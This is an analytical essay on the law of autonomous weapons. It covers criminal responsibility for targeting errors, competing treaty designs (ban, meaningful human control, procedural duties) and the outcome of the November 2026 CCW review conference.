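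Bo's 2025 essay in the Harvard National Security Journal replies to Heller but also challenges Trumbull. Bo agrees that the gap already exists but does not think it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can measure Heller's comparison, because there are few statistics on human targeting errors, and human and machine errors cause one another. For instance, people label the data that train a system, and the system then influences which targets people choose. Bo cites a report that Israeli personnel using Lavender, a system that suggests people to target, spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. A human made the final decision but probably knew little about the risk of error. If the legal test depends on awareness of that risk, such haste could protect the person who approved the strike, unless a court treated their failure to check as recklessness.

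Bo wants lawyers to reconsider what counts as the criminal act, what mental state a prosecutor must prove, and how to establish causation. She expects more cases about failures to supervise a system, and a shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk. That shift would bring the law close to Trumbull's recklessness test, so they differ less about the mental element than they appear to. Trumbull presents the test as a way of applying existing law, while Bo thinks the law's basic concepts may have to change. They disagree more deeply about whether judging individuals one at a time can deal with errors that arise from a whole system. When Bo wrote, no court had tried a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

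Mako suggests more specific remedies. He first says that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it assumes control over human subordinates, but later recommends it for punishing commanders who knew or should have known about serious defects. These claims are hard to reconcile unless he means that courts should adapt the doctrine to weapons. A "should have known" standard would cover some negligent commanders whom Trumbull's test would not, including one who never asked for the drone's test results. Mako also wants systems to keep logs and the law to divide responsibility among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risks each controls.

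Dividing responsibility in this way would also address Bo's worry that courts will blame the wrong person. She reports that in aviation, pilots remained responsible for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A commander who launches a drone is similarly the person nearest to the strike, but perhaps not the one who could most easily have prevented it. Trumbull's test protects a commander who could not have known about the defect. To hold a tester responsible for keeping quiet about it, states would also need to give testers a clear duty to report what they find and make serious failures to report punishable.

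## Deciding whether a new treaty is needed

States could use their own military law to require weapons testers to report failures, or they could include that duty in a treaty with other rules for autonomous weapons. In 2020 Trumbull wanted governments to stop debating a ban and work out how to apply international humanitarian law. By 2024 he wanted the United States to help write a treaty, although he still opposed a ban.

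### The case against a ban

Campaigners were asking for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, which would take effect before most armed forces had them. The introduction to Trumbull's 2020 article contains several objections to this, but only two are clearly his own. He argues that autonomy is a matter of degree, so it is not obvious where a ban should begin, and that military powers would carry on regardless. The United States, Russia and China were investing heavily in AI because they expected it to give them an advantage, and Trumbull thought the debate over a ban was "unlikely to deter many States" from pursuing more autonomy. His prediction covers only the debate, and a treaty in force might deter some governments that years of talks have not.

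Trumbull gives the remaining objections in a paragraph about the views of the major military powers. These states argue that IHL is sufficient and that autonomous weapons may put fewer civilians at risk. Trumbull adds that a fast-changing technology would be very hard to regulate, that much of it is dual-use (it has civilian as well as military uses), and that a ban would be difficult to verify or enforce. He does not disagree with any of these points, but he is mainly reporting what states say.

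Verification is the most serious of these problems. Two drones may be identical except that the software in one requires an operator's approval before it dives. An inspector could not tell them apart by examining the hardware, and an armed force could change the setting after the inspector left. Dual use is a weaker objection by itself, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons made from chemicals that industry also uses, though its inspectors have factories and stockpiles to look for. Some bans also operate without inspections, such as the one on lasers designed to blind people, which the CCW's members adopted in 1995 before armies had brought these weapons into general use.

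Trumbull's alternative in 2020 was a set of non-binding good practices for quality control, testing, failsafes and training. According to The Regulatory Review, he thought a universal testing standard was impractical because states reveal little about their weapons reviews and would struggle to coordinate. He suggested modelling the practices on the Pentagon's directive on autonomy and the CCW's Protocol V, which deals with explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells.

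### Three designs for a treaty

In July 2024 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. That October, in his essay for the website Lawfare, Trumbull considered what such a treaty might contain.

A treaty could ban a category of weapon, as the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do. Trumbull thinks this is unlikely to work. Governments still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon after a decade of talks, and he sees nothing inherently wrong with autonomy. Autopilots have made flying safer, and a weapon that consistently told soldiers from civilians would cause little concern under IHL. Even a weapon that could do this only in some places might be lawful away from towns.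 He also thinks mines were easier to give up because they have limited military value, whereas autonomous weapons can process data and act much faster than people. He reads Guterres's prohibition as covering weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause superfluous injury. IHL already bans those, so on that reading the prohibition would add very little.

A treaty could instead require "meaningful human control", which most members of the expert group in Geneva support, though they have not agreed on what it means. In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) note that a broad definition could count human involvement at any stage, including the weapon's design or the decision to deploy it. Their own, narrower definition requires that an operator be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the attack. Trumbull's hypothetical school-bus drone would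 meet the broad definition because its operator chooses the area, timing and munition, but it would fail the narrow one if nobody could communicate with it after launch.

The United States and a minority of other states object that the phrase is vague, suggests physical control, and doesn't describe weapons already in service. Arguably, nobody "controls" an anti-vehicle mine once soldiers have laid it. Trumbull is more sympathetic and finds some duty of human involvement "intuitively appealing", because a weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective endangers civilians and has no military purpose. He also thinks advanced militaries could accept the vagueness. They must already take "all feasible precautions" under IHL, a standard that leaves them some discretion and becomes clearer through practice. He doubts whether negotiators can agree on how much human involvement to require,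 and in what form.

The United States objects to a particular standard of control, not to human involvement as such. Trumbull points out that in 2021 it joined a UN statement that people need to exert "control, judgement and involvement" over weapons. It also proposed, with nine other countries, that states develop autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control the weapons' effects as IHL requires. But in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that no single threshold could suit both a defensive counter-drone system and a loitering munition over a city, and that a fixed threshold would hamper forces whose enemies had no such limits.

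Judgement and "control" differ in practice. A commander can use judgement and care before launch and then lose all contact with the weapon, while "control" suggests that someone can still affect what it does. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, who wrote the Lieber Institute article, see real flexibility in the American approach but warn that it may become "more formal than substantive" without minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter control of high-risk functions.

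### Why Trumbull prefers procedural duties

Trumbull favours a treaty that would require states to review weapons, test them rigorously, assess their risks and train the people who use them. A state might have to repeat the review during a weapon's life, or before using it in a different environment. The expert group already agrees that these safeguards are important, which makes them easier to negotiate than a ban. They would also change the law for some important countries. The United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so its duty to review new weapons does not bind them.

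This doesn't contradict what he wrote about testing in 2020, because a treaty can require every state to test without requiring them all to use the same test. But a duty to test doesn't require a weapon to meet any particular level of performance. A state could test the school-bus drone, measure its error rate, train its operators and deploy it without breaking the treaty, leaving only the ordinary rules of IHL to protect the children on the bus.

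Governments would struggle to check how well other states had tested their weapons, so verification is a problem for Trumbull's treaty as well as for a ban. It is probably less serious for his treaty, because a state that skimps on testing mostly gains an unreliable weapon, while a state that cheats on a ban gains a weapon its rivals have given up.

Trumbull thinks the main obstacle is political. Many states, especially in the Global South but also in Europe, fear that procedural rules would legitimise autonomous weapons, and he expects them to reject a treaty that contains only such rules. He therefore accepts that most states will insist on some positive obligation, and wants the United States to help make it consistent with responsible military practice.

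He returns to Protocol V for the details. It combines binding duties, such as clearing unexploded munitions after the fighting, with a non-binding technical annex of suggested best practice. An annex on autonomous weapons could recommend limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, ways for it to deactivate or destroy itself, and other precautions to protect civilians. A non-binding annex makes sense for measures that need to vary by weapon. A six-hour limit might be far too long for a drone above a town and pointless for an anti-missile gun on a ship. The disadvantage is that a state could ignore every recommendation and still comply with the treaty.

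Trumbull thinks the United States should take part in negotiating a treaty even if it never joins, largely for strategic reasons. A treaty would not bind the United States unless it ratified, but one written without American participation could still damage the country's reputation, complicate operations with allies who had joined, and further fragment IHL. It could also stigmatise weapons that the treaty allowed, because secrecy would prevent the United States from proving that they complied. He would prefer the expert group to develop shared understandings and good practices, and identify gaps in the law, before anyone negotiated a treaty.

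His position has thus changed less than it may appear. In 2020 he proposed only voluntary practices for making the weapons more reliable. In 2024 he accepted binding procedural duties and perhaps a duty of human involvement, and wrote that the United States could build trust by acknowledging that new weapons may warrant new rules. He still rejects a ban on a category of weapon and leaves many of the practical precautions voluntary. He also does not say that IHL has failed, since one can believe both that existing law is adequate and that a modest treaty would improve compliance with it.

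### Objections from the ICRC and Human Rights Watch

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch direct their arguments at governments rather than at Trumbull by name. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict all others. On 18 November 2026, it warned that states had to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for similar prohibitions.

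Trumbull can reply that IHL already bans the most unpredictable weapons and that weapons reviewers can restrict the use of others. This is reasonable, but states might still disagree about how much unpredictability is too much.

Trumbull has more difficulty with the proposal to ban weapons that target people. Unlike a tank, a soldier can stop being a lawful target by surrendering or collapsing from wounds. A civilian can also look like an attacker, as Pacholska's villagers did. A ban on targeting people is also easier to define than a ban on autonomy, because it depends on what the weapon attacks. Trumbull's argument about circumstances still helps him a little, since an automatic gun might be lawful in a fenced strip that civilians never enter. But enemy soldiers can surrender there too, so the gun would have to recognise surrender or somebody would have to be able to stop it.

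The ICRC and Trumbull are closer on the restrictions. Both want limits on area and duration, which Trumbull proposes in his annex. They differ over whether a state that ignores the limits has broken the law.

Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published a few days before the November conference, that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Its best argument for new law is in Human Rights Watch (2021), which treated the need to clarify the existing rules as a reason for a binding treaty. States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is adequate. Two governments can both promise to obey IHL and then build weapons with very different levels of human involvement. Trumbull could answer that state practice will clarify the rules, as it has for other vague standards. But armed forces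 keep much of this practice secret, and some of the clarification may come only after strikes on civilians.

Human Rights Watch also rejects the claim that a treaty would be too hard to draft because the technology is new. It argues that negotiators can borrow from existing international law and from non-binding principles on AI. This is fair, since the CCW's protocols show several ways to write a weapons treaty, but borrowed wording would not settle what human control means.

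Human Rights Watch also makes an argument based on human rights law, which Trumbull's 2020 article does not set out to analyse. It says that developing and training AI-based weapons would probably require mass surveillance, which would violate the right to privacy. A drone that recognises tanks or radar signals doesn't need data about the population, so the objection applies mainly to weapons that identify people.

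### Weapons that never hold back

Shany and Shereshevsky object to using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, even assuming the weapons can follow IHL as well as humans or better. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to. A human can therefore decide not to shoot, while an autonomous weapon may use force against every lawful target it finds.

Shany and Shereshevsky's best example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, as discussed by the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire, partly because someone holding up his trousers looked like a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". Others have used such stories to argue that soldiers, unlike machines, feel compassion. The usual objection is that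 soldiers also feel anger and fear, which lead them to kill people they should have spared. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this objection by valuing the choice itself, whatever the soldier's reason. They think both the person aiming and the person in danger keep some dignity when the outcome remains open.

They also argue that if armies replaced soldiers with machines that always fired when permitted, a war could constantly involve as much force as the law allows. People would lose the protection that human restraint had given them, even though the rules of IHL would be the same.

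Trumbull could reply that a person still makes the choice, but earlier. A commander can decide not to launch the weapon, or can program it to ignore retreating soldiers. Long-range artillery also kills people the gunner never sees, and few lawyers consider it unlawful for that reason. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish a machine's attack from that of a soldier who relies on coordinates from a distant command centre.

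These replies weaken the argument considerably, but they don't fully answer the example of Orwell's soldier. A commander who programs restraint must think of the situation beforehand, and nobody would have thought to write a rule about a soldier holding up his trousers. The loss of restraint is greatest where a machine would replace a soldier who can see the person he is aiming at, and much smaller where it would replace a missile aimed at a radar. The argument therefore supports the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people better than it supports a rule for all autonomous weapons.

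Shany and Shereshevsky also concede two points that help Trumbull. First, their case would weaken if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, or if engineers could build machines that held back as people do. Second, they find it difficult to say that existing law prohibits the weapons. They look for a duty of human control in IHL's general principle of humanity, and find more support in human rights law. But they recall that in 2009 the ICRC relied on general principles to argue that forces should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and key states and commentators largely rejected the argument. If states want to protect the choice not to kill, a treaty would be a much firmer basis than an interpretation of existing law.

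### The November 2026 conference

In 2024 Trumbull called a binding treaty "seemingly inevitable" and expected negotiations to begin within a few years. The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 was an early test of that prediction. In September the expert group had adopted a final report, which Human Rights Watch considered a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed starting negotiations. Campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against. But the CCW works by consensus, and on the conference's opening day Le Poidevin reported that the US and Russia looked set to resist negotiations (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026).

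The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view the outcome pessimistically.

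Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the text changed, though it is partisan because Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By Thursday evening, rival wording had appeared for both "negotiate" and "protocol". During Friday night, the treaty's supporters offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they have not settled its legal status. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

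One of the abandoned drafts resembled Trumbull's proposal, since Protocol V also combines binding duties with non-binding advice. The draft left its contents open, while Trumbull would have filled his treaty mainly with reviews, testing and training, so the draft's failure doesn't show that his treaty would have failed. But it suggests that a modest treaty isn't enough to win over a government that refuses to negotiate at all.

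The result also makes one of his reasons for optimism look weak. In 2023 the CCW told its experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and Trumbull took this as a sign that military powers might be growing more open to steps towards a treaty. Three years later there was still no agreement on whether the instrument should be binding. But he was right that the United States would resist binding rules.

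Trumbull's forecast could still come true. He expected negotiations within a few years in "some forum", not necessarily the CCW, and that time has not run out. Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. In the UN General Assembly, for example, neither Russia nor the United States would have a veto. Trumbull doubts that a treaty without the military powers would do much to stop them developing the weapons. But the United States would face the choice he described in 2024, between helping to write rules it may never accept and letting other countries write them without it.
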